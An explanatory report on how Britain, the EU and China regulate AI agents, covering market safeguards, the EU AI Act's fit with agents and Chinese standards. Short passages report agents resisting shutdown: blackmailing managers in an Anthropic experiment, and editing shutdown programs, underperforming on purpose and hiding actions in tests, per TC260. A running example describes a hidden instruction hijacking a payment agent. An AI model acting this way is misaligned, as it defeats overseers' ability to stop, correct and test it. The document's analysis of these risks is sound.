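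This is still mostly a future risk. Breeden says trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she expects this could change quickly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on experimental simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. In April it cited such work in rejecting a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Even if simulations show which designs are dangerous, supervisors would still need to know which ones firms use.

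Breeden said in the speech that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed", which left room for new rules but did not promise any. Reuters' report by Seers (2026) made the speech sound more decisive, presenting it as a signal that the Bank saw a need for bespoke AI regulation after years of insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient. Still, an official who helps run the existing system had said publicly that it might not be enough.

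### Circuit breakers, stop switches and fail-over

Breeden suggested that markets might need guardrails like circuit breakers or "kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move by more than a set amount. In the sequence above, it would interrupt the loop after the third step and give people time to discover that the headline was false. It is fairly robust because it works without information about who is selling or why. But if the agents receive the same inputs when trading resumes, they may sell again.

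A technical stop switch could be more selective. An authority or an exchange might use it to halt only the agents running on a particular faulty model, while everyone else kept trading. But it would first have to identify those agents, which at present it could hardly do in the seconds available. Stopping an agent partway through a job can also cause harm. For example, a fund whose agent has bought only one half of a hedge may be more exposed than before. Someone also has to decide when to use the switch, and a false alarm in a large market would be expensive.

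Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, such as keeping a market orderly. This would address the cause of the problem, but it would be hard to enforce because a fund whose agent held back during a crash might lose money to funds whose agents did not.

Fail-over duties address a different danger, that of a cyberattack disabling a bank's systems. In a fail-over, a standby system takes over when the main one stops. Breeden asked whether key firms should have completely separate standby capabilities, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. Separation matters because a standby that runs the same software has the same flaws, so an attacker's agent that got into the first system could get into the second the same way.

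Breeden also pointed to Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme of 2022 as a model for letting one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption. If a bank were disabled, its customers might still be able to withdraw cash elsewhere. Duplicate systems are expensive and sit idle most of the time, so banks are unlikely to build enough of them voluntarily. She raised these ideas as questions, and none was yet a requirement.

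The government is considering changes to payments law, and the Treasury plans to consult on how payments regulation should adapt to agents. Breeden listed unsettled issues such as how a user gives secure consent to a series of transactions and who is liable for an erroneous one. Even in Britain, then, existing law may be only a starting point for payments, where agents handle people's money most directly.

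### What bank supervisors are asking

Supervisors elsewhere are also using powers they already have. The Reuters journalists Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that in October 2026 three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced AI. The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used agents in cyber defence and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The journalists also reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The report relies on six unnamed people, so it is better evidence of the supervisors' concerns than of what the banks told them.

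These conversations show existing supervision at its best. Banks depend on their supervisors' goodwill and so have a strong reason to answer, whereas Meta could turn down a test and launch anyway. But a bank can describe only its own systems and what its suppliers tell it. It may know little about the model those systems run on, and nothing about agents that outsiders use to attack it. Anand and colleagues mention a recent hack of South Korean banks in which, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent together with Anthropic's Claude Code. Questioning the banks beforehand would not have revealed either tool.

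Britain has a partial remedy in its Critical Third Parties regime, which lets financial supervisors oversee certain outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Charltons Quantum reports that Rathi told firms to prepare for greater scrutiny under the regime. It could extend to the companies behind the models, but only where finance depends on them heavily enough. A developer whose agent is popular with consumers but little used by banks might remain outside it.

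### The Dubai regulator's analysis

The Dubai Financial Services Authority, which regulates firms in the city's international financial centre, has given the clearest account of what a single supervisor cannot see. Its paper *Frontier and agentic AI*, written with a Cambridge research initiative and based on information up to 23 October 2026, examines cyber resilience under the headings of speed, reach, authority and trust. It focuses on the deployed system rather than the model, covering what the system can access, what authority it holds and which critical operations it can affect.

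Speed concerns whether a firm can close a weakness before an attacker uses it. Authority concerns whether a firm controls the outcomes it intended as well as the actions it permitted. The furniture maker's agent was permitted to pay the invoice because the amount was within its limit, but the firm intended the money to go to the timber supplier. A supervisor who checked only the payment limit would have found nothing wrong.

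The DFSA looks at recovery after an incident under the heading of trust. Getting a system running again is not enough if its records are false. If the furniture maker had restored its purchasing agent from a copy made after the attack, it would have restored the thief's bank details too, and the agent would have paid the next invoice into the same account.

Reach is the hardest of the four for existing law to deal with. A bank that buys from several suppliers may believe it has spread its risk even though they all rely on the same model, cloud infrastructure or identity service. Defensive measures can make matters worse. A bank that disconnects a compromised service protects itself, but if 20 banks do so within the same minute, they may cut off payments between them. The DFSA's Cambridge partner concludes that no single firm or country's authorities could fully judge either problem alone.

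The DFSA states that the paper is not policy and creates no supervisory requirements, but the paper's point about the limits of a supervisor's reach also applies in London and Frankfurt. A supervisor can ask each of its banks which models their agents use. No one is currently responsible for collecting the answers that would show that 30 banks in five countries rely on the same model.

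## Product-safety legislation: the European Union's AI Act

The European Union relies less on companies' goodwill than Britain, where Meta could decline a regulator's test of its agent and launch anyway. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is one binding law for all sectors and all 27 member states. It works like the EU's product-safety rules, which require the maker of a lift or a toy to show that the product meets set requirements before selling it. Authorities can later take the product off the market if it proves unsafe.

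### The case for one binding law

Before writing any code, a company that wants to build a recruitment agent can read in the Act what it will have to document, test and disclose. Its customers can read these requirements too, and its competitors across the EU must meet them. A British firm, by contrast, has to work out for itself what a general duty, such as avoiding foreseeable harm, requires of an agent.

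Checks before sale matter most where people are unlikely to notice the harm. If an agent wrongly rejects an applicant, she may never find out why, so a regulator that waited for complaints would miss her case.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets out the powers of the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, over the AI systems it supervises. The AI Office can enter business premises, withdraw a product from the market, and order a company to provide access to a system and explain it. A company that refuses an inspection can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of 36.5 billion euros, that would be up to 5 million euros a day. The AI Office can also make a company's promises binding and reopen the case if the company breaks them, whereas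 Meta's monitoring scheme with the British data-protection regulator is voluntary.

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU, for example in California.

The comparison with lifts makes the Act sound somewhat stricter than it is, though. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not require regulators to approve AI systems before sale. Providers mostly classify and assess their own systems, and need an outside assessor only in limited circumstances.

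### How the Act covers agents

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before agents were common, and the Act does not define them. It defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an online answer for companies, the Commission takes the view that the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents".

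The lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky was less sure, and warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions, according to *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Paying an invoice, for example, is arguably an action rather than a prediction or a recommendation. The Commission's reading still looks stronger, because the words "such as" leave the definition's list of outputs open and an agent that pays an invoice has decided to pay it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

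Some of the Act's duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, who must document the models and tell the firms that build on them what the models can and cannot do. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them under attack, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it belongs in this group.

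A voluntary Code of Practice spells out these duties. Providers that follow it have to assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They also have to test models with tools and scaffolding attached, because a model that seems harmless in conversation may be dangerous once it can run programs. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

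Every agent is also subject to the Act's prohibitions, for example on harmful manipulation. If an agent interacts with people or generates content, transparency duties apply, so people should know they are dealing with a machine.

The heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) describe two types. The first is AI systems that are safety components or products covered by existing EU product law, such as lifts and vehicles. The second is systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes employment, education and credit scoring.

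Intended purpose is an awkward test for an agent that can do almost anything its user asks. The draft guidelines would make the test harder to evade by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if such uses were feasible and foreseeable. The software vendor Enzai also reads the guidelines as treating several agents that work towards one high-risk decision as a single system, so a provider could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the work between agents.

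National market-surveillance authorities, which already check other products on sale, enforce most of the rules on AI systems. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It also has sole charge of systems that come from the same company or group as the model they are built on, and of those built into very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and some systems from financial institutions.

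If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent that ran on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both the agent and the model. If a small firm in Lyon built a similar agent on OpenAI's model, a French authority would supervise the firm and the AI Office would supervise the model. A national authority that suspects a breach in a case under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

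### A recruitment agent and a travel-booking agent

Suppose a software firm sells a hotel chain an agent that reads job applications, scores them and invites the top 20 candidates to interview. Employment is on the Annex III list, so the agent is high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that human involvement does not affect classification under the draft guidelines, so the agent would still be high-risk if a recruiter approved the 20 names. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. An agent that only converted applications to a common format might qualify, but one that picks the candidates is very unlikely to.

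Once the high-risk rules apply, the software firm will have to manage risks throughout the agent's life, check its data for bias, write technical documentation and design the agent so that people can oversee it. It will also have to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, assess its own compliance and register the agent in an EU database before selling it. The hotel chain will have to follow the firm's instructions, assign competent staff, monitor the agent, keep its logs and inform applicants. As a private employer, it will not have to carry out the fundamental rights assessment that the Act requires of public bodies and of companies that use AI for credit scoring or certain insurance decisions.

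Now suppose another firm sells an agent that books trips. The agent can read its user's calendar and mailbox and pay with the user's card. None of the high-risk duties apply, because travel is not on the list and the agent is not a safety component. The provider must be open about the use of AI, avoid the prohibited practices and support its staff in learning about AI. But the Act sets no standard of accuracy that the user could cite if the agent booked a flight to the wrong city. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that other EU laws still apply, including data-protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act.

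The duties differ because the Act sorts systems by purpose and gives most weight to decisions about people's safety, rights and prospects. This is defensible, since a lost job usually matters more than a wrong ticket. But the classification takes little account of what a system has permission to do. The recruitment agent may only read files and send invitations, while the travel-booking agent has a mailbox and a payment card, which makes it much more useful to a thief who hijacks it.

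The furniture maker's purchasing agent, which pays a timber supplier, would probably also fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's requirement that high-risk systems withstand outsiders' attempts to manipulate them would then not apply to it.

An agent's risk category can change with its use. The industry group AAIF gives the example of a company that connects a document summariser to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. Whoever makes such a change becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An office manager who asks a general assistant to rank 30 applicants could therefore make her employer a provider without realising it.

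### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties for the recruitment agent do not apply yet. The amending law postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the National Law Review, the start date for employment and the other Annex III uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Official Journal published the amending law on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

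| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, and measures to improve staff's knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
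| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The exemption for existing systems may matter as much for agents as the new dates. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A firm that launches its recruitment agent in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements. The amending law does not specify whether adding a tool or updating the model counts as a significant change. If it does, most agents would lose the exemption within months; otherwise, some could keep it for years.

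The Commission has given little guidance specific to agents. Its online answer calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary at this stage", and its draft high-risk guidelines cover AI systems generally. On 20 July it published final guidelines on transparency. These are not binding either, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

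More may follow. The AI Office has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including work on evaluating agents. The amending law lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies for which outside assessors can seek official designation, which suggests that lawmakers expect assessing agents to require some separate expertise.

### Where the Act fits agents badly

Even when all the duties apply, they may not suit agents well. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system with clear limits, fairly stable risks and an obvious division of responsibility, but agents often have none of these.

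The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. This works for a program that recognises images, because someone can check its answers, but it is harder to apply to an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. Such an agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single decision is plainly correct. Similarly, two experienced recruiters could disagree about which 20 applicants to invite.

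The Act's robustness requirement is more promising, but it concentrates on technical faults and remedies such as backup systems. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent instructed to promote American industry learned that its managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they dropped the plan. Backup systems would not have prevented that threat, nor would they have stopped the pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that researchers found had colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense.

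The Act handles misuse mainly through duties on the most capable models. Many of the usual safeguards screen for a single harmful request, but an agent can do harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent. For example, a hijacked financial-advice agent might give mostly sensible advice while steering its user towards bad decisions over several weeks. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's list of attacks poorly suited to agents. This criticism is less convincing because the list includes inputs designed to make a model err, which arguably covers hidden text in an email. The larger weakness is that the duty to guard against these attacks protects only users of high-risk systems.

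They also criticise the Act for doing little about unequal access to agents, which may most benefit people who already have money and skills. Most of its provisions on access are voluntary. This seems a weak objection, because product-safety laws aren't generally meant to widen access to products.

The related point about unfair decisions is stronger. The Act lets providers use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to look for bias, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. An agent that keeps adapting would need repeated checks, so its provider might need the data again after deleting it.

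Critics of the Act's institutions object first to industry's influence. Companies supply most members of the committee that writes the technical standards, and even a finished standard on accuracy may describe how to measure accuracy without setting a minimum. Providers also decide which category their own systems belong to, though in one study of 106 uses of AI, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

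Providers submit much of their information before a product goes on sale, so Gardhouse and colleagues call for ongoing information about how agents behave. This would take far more of regulators' time.

The AI Office may not have that time. In late 2025 it had 125 staff in six units, whose work goes well beyond enforcement. METR, one of the research organisations that examined the Hugging Face breach, employs 30 people to study a much narrower set of risks. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 200 staff to implement the Act. Recruitment is difficult, partly because other employers pay more. A senior technical specialist at the AI Office earns $52,000 to $109,000 a year in basic pay, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute and often more than $241,000 at AI companies' European offices. It is also unclear where the AI Office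 would get the computing power to test advanced models.

### Which gaps need new law

Defenders of the Act can reply that its general terms leave room for agents. "Appropriate" accuracy can mean one thing for an image classifier and another for a recruitment agent, and guidelines and standards can explain the difference without a new vote in Parliament. The draft guidelines already clarify "intended purpose" in a similar way. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves accept that the robustness requirement could cover failures that arise when several agents interact. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, argue that oversight should shift to the "orchestration layer", where agents interact across systems. Standards could probably adopt part of that proposal.

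Guidance would be enough to solve several of the problems, such as how to measure a recruitment agent's performance or when a new tool counts as a significant change. But companies can contest non-binding guidelines in court, and general terms leave providers a lot of discretion.

Monitoring is limited mostly by staff and money. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can already demand access, order companies to keep data, appoint outside experts and recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. More powers would achieve little without people to use them. Under the amending law, the AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", but the amount is left to the EU's budget process. National authorities will also need specialists and will recruit from the same small pool.

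The law itself also has gaps. Deployers decide which tools and permissions an agent gets, but their duties are light even for high-risk systems. The amending law lets authorities fine high-risk providers and their suppliers if they fail to agree in writing on the information and access that compliance requires. However, it exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools, on which an agent may depend heavily. The exemption protects volunteers from paperwork they could not handle but leaves some of an agent's most important parts outside the requirement.

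The largest legal gap is in the high-risk list. The Commission can add uses within the areas already listed, but ordinary travel booking and purchasing fall outside them. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's main problem is its poor fit with agents rather than its scope. This is persuasive for the recruitment agent, but scope is at least as serious a problem for agents that book trips or pay invoices, because the Act's strongest duties do not apply to them.

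Laws in California and New York take a different approach, placing the heaviest duties on large developers rather than on particular uses. Such a law could apply to the developer of a popular travel-booking agent, but it could fail to cover a capable agent from a small firm.

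## State filing, registration and national standards in China

China has no general AI law like the EU's. Its main document on agents is the Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026, a policy plan from the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its 38 points promote agents and set limits on them. A standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration supplies much of the technical detail.

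### The case for promoting and limiting agents together

The three bodies expect agents to change how Chinese factories, hospitals and government offices work. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes this as treating agents as future digital infrastructure rather than just another application of language models. A government that takes this view has a reason to act early, because changing how agents identify themselves or exchange permissions becomes expensive once millions of them deal with one another.

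In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official of the cyberspace regulator told reporters that agents had made work and daily life much easier, but that their autonomy and extensive permissions had also led to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over their behaviour. The official said the government therefore had to pursue development and security together. The official also cited a target that the State Council, China's cabinet, had set in August 2025 for new smart devices, agents and similar applications to reach adoption of more than 70% by 2027.

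The state research institute CAICT had similarly argued in January, in its AI safety governance report *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), that the industry can grow sustainably only if safety is part of development itself. In the China Daily interview *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng argues that precautions should match the specific risks that appear as the technology develops, rather than follow a fixed balance between safety and innovation.

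Acting early has practical advantages, because a developer can easily add a payment limit or an activity log while designing an agent, and a government that plans to use many agents itself can insist on both. But the Opinions emphasise promotion more than governance. Of the 38 points, 19 describe uses to encourage, including credit approval, medical diagnosis, court paperwork and administrative approvals, while ten deal with security and governance. Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", although the authorities plan to start with the easier uses and proceed step by step, according to Sinocism's translation.

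### Which decisions an agent may take

The sixth point of the Opinions divides decisions into three classes: those only the user can make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make on its own. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them, and the agent must stay within what the user has authorised.

The Opinions do not assign specific decisions to classes. Geopolitechs lists product features left unclassified, such as placing orders, making payments, deleting files, emailing customers and submitting government forms. Developers will have to classify these themselves until a regulator or standards body does.

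The result depends heavily on easily overlooked details. The furniture maker's stolen payment was within its agent's limit, but if the developer had allowed only the user to change suppliers' bank details, the thief's hidden instruction would have failed before any money moved.

The user's final say is harder to put into practice because the Opinions do not specify when the user must have the chance to object. It is much less useful if the user learns of a payment after the money has left the account than if the agent waits for an answer before paying.

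### Filing for sensitive uses and self-assessment for the rest

The cyberspace authorities and the relevant sector regulators are first to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors, and then to apply the filing, testing and recall requirements described earlier. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the authorities rely on information reporting, online platforms' rules, self-assessment and self-regulation.

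For example, the health authorities and the cyberspace regulator might allow agents to draft reports on hospital scans but not to choose a treatment. A developer would file its report-writing agent together with test results, and hospitals would start using it. If an update later made the agent miss small fractures, the authorities could order the developer to recall it. A developer whose agent takes minutes at office meetings would only have to check its own compliance and publish its terms.

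Chinese regulators already run a filing system for generative AI models, so filing agents would extend an existing practice. The scheme is more flexible than the EU's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses in the law itself. Chinese regulators could add payments or travel booking without new legislation, and so cover purchasing agents, which fall outside the Act's strictest duties. However, the Opinions do not list sensitive uses, so companies cannot check in advance which uses count.

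The Opinions support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, the media and public security. Geopolitechs expects the strictest treatment for agents in finance, medicine, government approvals, the courts and public security, where developers would need test documents, outside evaluations and traceable records as well as a capable model.

In low-risk cases, the authorities rely heavily on the companies that run app stores and development platforms. They want these companies to write fair rules, user agreements and privacy policies that set out each side's rights and responsibilities. Industry bodies are also to run a credit system that would rate companies and penalise them for misconduct such as false advertising or concealing defects, but it is voluntary, so companies likely to be penalised have little reason to join.

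The authorities also encourage industry associations and large companies to write their own rules, and industry pacts followed in July and November 2026. A company that breaks a pact may embarrass itself in front of its peers and the officials who encouraged it to sign, but the pacts are not law and do not bind developers that never joined.

### The proposed registration platforms

The registration platforms proposed in the Opinions would go beyond filing by giving each agent a digital identity, letting others search for it and publishing what it can do. They would serve other agents as well as officials. They could also hold information about each agent's developer, interfaces, operation and any certificates.

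Suppose a hotel's booking agent receives a request from an unfamiliar AI travel agent. A working registry would let the hotel's agent look up the sender, confirm which company is responsible for it and check whether it can make payments, instead of having to rely on the sender's own claims. A separate national standard on agents' digital IDs deals with part of this problem.

The Opinions list the registration platforms under foundations for development, alongside internet protocols and payments between agents, rather than under security. This suggests that the authorities see a registry mainly as something the market needs. It could still become a powerful supervisory tool if registration were required to use payment services or public websites. However, the Opinions propose only to "explore" the idea, and they do not name an operator, set a date or make registration compulsory.

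### What is binding

The Opinions contain no fines or compliance dates. They mostly use verbs such as "explore", "encourage", "support" and "guide", and are addressed to officials more than to companies.

| Measure in the Opinions | Strength of the commitment | What would make it binding on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors | Instruction to regulators, within existing laws and standards | A sector rule or a regulator's order |
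| Mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, the media and public security | Support for writing them | Publication of each standard |
| The user's final say over an agent's decisions | Principle without a penalty | A law, rule or mandatory standard |
| Self-assessment and platform rules for low-risk uses | Encouragement and guidance | Mostly contracts with platforms |
| Registration platforms | Proposal to explore | A rule that makes registration compulsory |
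| Credit evaluation | Voluntary scheme | The company's decision to join |

News reports sometimes make the guidelines sound stricter. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article, reports that they "require developers" to improve at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. In Geopolitechs' translation, that passage is about developing the technical tools to do this and sets no pass-or-fail test for developers.

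Existing laws still apply to agents, and some new AI rules impose duties. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures on ethics review, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An institution may hire an outside centre to review a project, but the same centre may not carry out both reviews. The final text dropped a phrase that asked for committees only "where conditions permit".

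An ethics review, like other checks made before launch, can miss permissions that an agent gains later. The Opinions offer little beyond clearer user agreements to settle who pays when an agent causes harm. The Supreme People's Court has dealt with that question in a separate opinion.

### Eleven threats and eight planned standards

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) is largely responsible for turning these general aims into technical requirements. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the committee is under the cyberspace regulator and has produced many of China's technical AI standards. TC260 made agent safety one of its six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026.

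In its 90-page report on agents, the committee examines how an agent perceives, plans, remembers and acts, and identifies 11 threats, each with countermeasures. Most of the threats are practical problems that companies already face, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to the next. The countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, takes as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

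The committee proposes eight new standards and wants to prioritize six of them over the next one to two years. The first on the list is a basic security framework for agents. Others cover security testing, connections between agents, collaboration among agents, and the classification of agent applications by security level. Concordia AI sees the report as a move from ad hoc warnings, like those about OpenClaw, to a more systematic approach. Concordia AI has since joined the committee's AI safety working group, so it is well informed but not detached.

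The Opinions depend most on the testing and classification standards. A regulator cannot reject a filing for poor test results until someone has defined the test, and it cannot apply stricter rules to riskier agents without a method for ranking them. If TC260 keeps to its timetable, the main standards could be ready in 2027 or 2028, by which time the 70% adoption target will be due.

Others have moved faster. The China Software Industry Association, a trade association, published a voluntary standard on agents' behaviour, *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), in October 2025, seven months before the Opinions. Engineers at China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, have submitted a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues,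 2026) sets out 55 measures of agent security. The draft has no official standing at the task force and expires in January 2027, but it fits the Chinese government's stated aim of helping to shape international standards.

### A security scale for assistant agents

On 10 June 2026 the state news site Xinhuanet, CAICT and other organisations published the most concrete Chinese guide to grading agents so far, which sets five security levels for assistant agents. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026) describes an L1 agent as meeting basic compliance requirements. An L2 agent can also keep audit records and resist ordinary attacks. At L5, the highest level, an agent should withstand long campaigns by skilled attackers and leave a record that investigators can trace.

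A higher level means that an agent is better protected, not that its work is more dangerous. A buyer has to judge the risk of the job first and then choose an agent with enough protection for it. Assessors can use document reviews, configuration checks, attempted break-ins and tests of the business process.

The guide sets requirements for each stage of a task, from the user's input to cooperation with other agents. An agent should resist prompt injection when it reads material, encrypt its memory and keep it separate between sessions, and call tools through a gateway that gives it only the access it needs. High-risk operations need human review.

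Three sectors face additional requirements. In finance, a person must review any operation that moves money, and the system must be able to trace each transaction. Medical agents may not replace a licensed doctor. AI agents used by government must keep data inside government systems, and their output must pass a review for ideological security. If the financial rule had applied to the furniture maker's agent, a person would have had to review the 4,800-euro payment, though a hurried employee might well have approved such a plausible invoice.

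The guide recommends that assistants draw on an authoritative body of knowledge, and the article presents the reporting of Xinhua, the state news agency behind the site, as a suitable one. The publisher therefore has an interest in this recommendation. A good source of facts can reduce an assistant's errors, but it doesn't stop a thief from changing a supplier's bank details.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

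TC260 released the third version of its general AI framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the cyberspace regulator guided the work, and research institutes and companies helped draft the framework. The framework sorts AI risks into three groups: flaws in the technology, risks in its use, and wider effects on society. It sets out technical and administrative responses, with separate guidance for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI systems.

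National Technical Committee 260's section on agents lists risks in four areas: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tools, and memory. It covers both attacks and failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent misunderstanding its task or storing information it should not. The furniture maker's loss would fall under both planning and memory.

The committee covers agent risk in a separate appendix, the "Agentic AI risk management framework". It is nine pages long in the Chinese text, more than the other two appendices combined. One of those covers the grading of AI risks in general. In the main text, the committee grades risks by where an AI system is used, how advanced it is and how widely it is used, and matches precautions to the grade. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the previous version used the same three criteria and had five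 levels, from low to extremely serious.

Scale is a sensible criterion, and the EU's list of high-risk uses lacks it. A flaw in a purchasing agent might cost one furniture maker a few thousand euros, but the same flaw in 100,000 firms could attract organised criminals. None of the three general criteria directly measures what an agent has permission to do, even though permissions come first in the committee's list of agent risks.

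The framework is not mandatory, so a supervisor could not fine a company for ignoring it, and customers could not assume that a company had followed it. Wen expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow, and the Carnegie Endowment thought the 2025 version could preview future standards and possibly regulations, which gives companies a practical reason to read it.

### How seriously China takes loss of control

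The three versions of the framework show growing concern about AI that escapes human control. The Straits Times reports that the 2024 version did not rule out that a future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of preventing loss of control. In the 2026 version, the committee applies that principle to agents by name.

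It also describes behaviour that industry reports say has already occurred. Besides the escapes from test environments, some models that were ordered to stop changed or disabled the program meant to shut them down and kept working. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. The committee concludes that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can interrupt AI systems and whether safety tests work.

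Many Chinese experts are less worried, according to Geopolitechs. They think American accounts of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. The committee's own examples weaken this argument, because a shutdown program offers no protection if the agent can edit it. Limits outside the agent's reach are more reliable. For example, an agent cannot raise a spending limit held by the bank, even if it can rewrite every file on its owner's computer.

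Outside assessors could check whether such limits hold. Chinese standards let developers commission third-party safety assessments, as the Straits Times notes, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

### The rules on human-like AI

China's most forceful recent AI rules cover AI companions. On 10 April 2026, the cyberspace regulator and four other agencies issued a binding regulation on AI services that offer continuous emotional interaction, effective 15 July. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes AI companions as chatbots built for personal, emotionally intense conversation, which users can often customise in intimate detail.

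The regulation bans companies from offering minors virtual partners or family members. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use companion services, and providers must offer different modes for different age groups. If a user appears to be at serious risk, for example of suicide, the provider must take necessary steps to help and must notify a guardian or emergency contact.

Before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly closed the personalised agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. These agents were companion-style characters that users could talk to, not software that pays invoices or runs programs. The regulation exempts productivity assistants and educational tutors, so it would not cover the furniture maker's purchasing agent.

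The agencies published a draft in December 2025 and had binding rules in force seven months later. The Implementation Opinions give no dates, but this precedent suggests that binding rules for other agents could follow quickly once the authorities decide to make them. If the reported closures were a response to the rules, large companies withdrew products without waiting for an inspection.

### The same ministries as promoters and supervisors

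The bodies that wrote the Opinions are responsible for both promoting the use of agents across the economy and preventing agents from causing harm. They also plan a set of indicators to measure how agents develop. An official deciding whether to recall a popular agent has a reason to wait for more evidence, because a recall could make the 70% adoption target harder to meet. Such mixed roles are not unusual, since Britain's financial regulator also helps firms try out agents, but a national adoption target makes the conflict stronger.

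The changes to the companion rules suggest that the agencies give industry's interests a lot of weight but do not always put them first. Between the draft and the final version, the agencies narrowed the scope, dropped a requirement for a person to take over the conversation in a crisis, and renamed a chapter on regulating services so that it also covered promoting them. Concordia AI thinks they removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. But the agencies also made the protection of children stricter.

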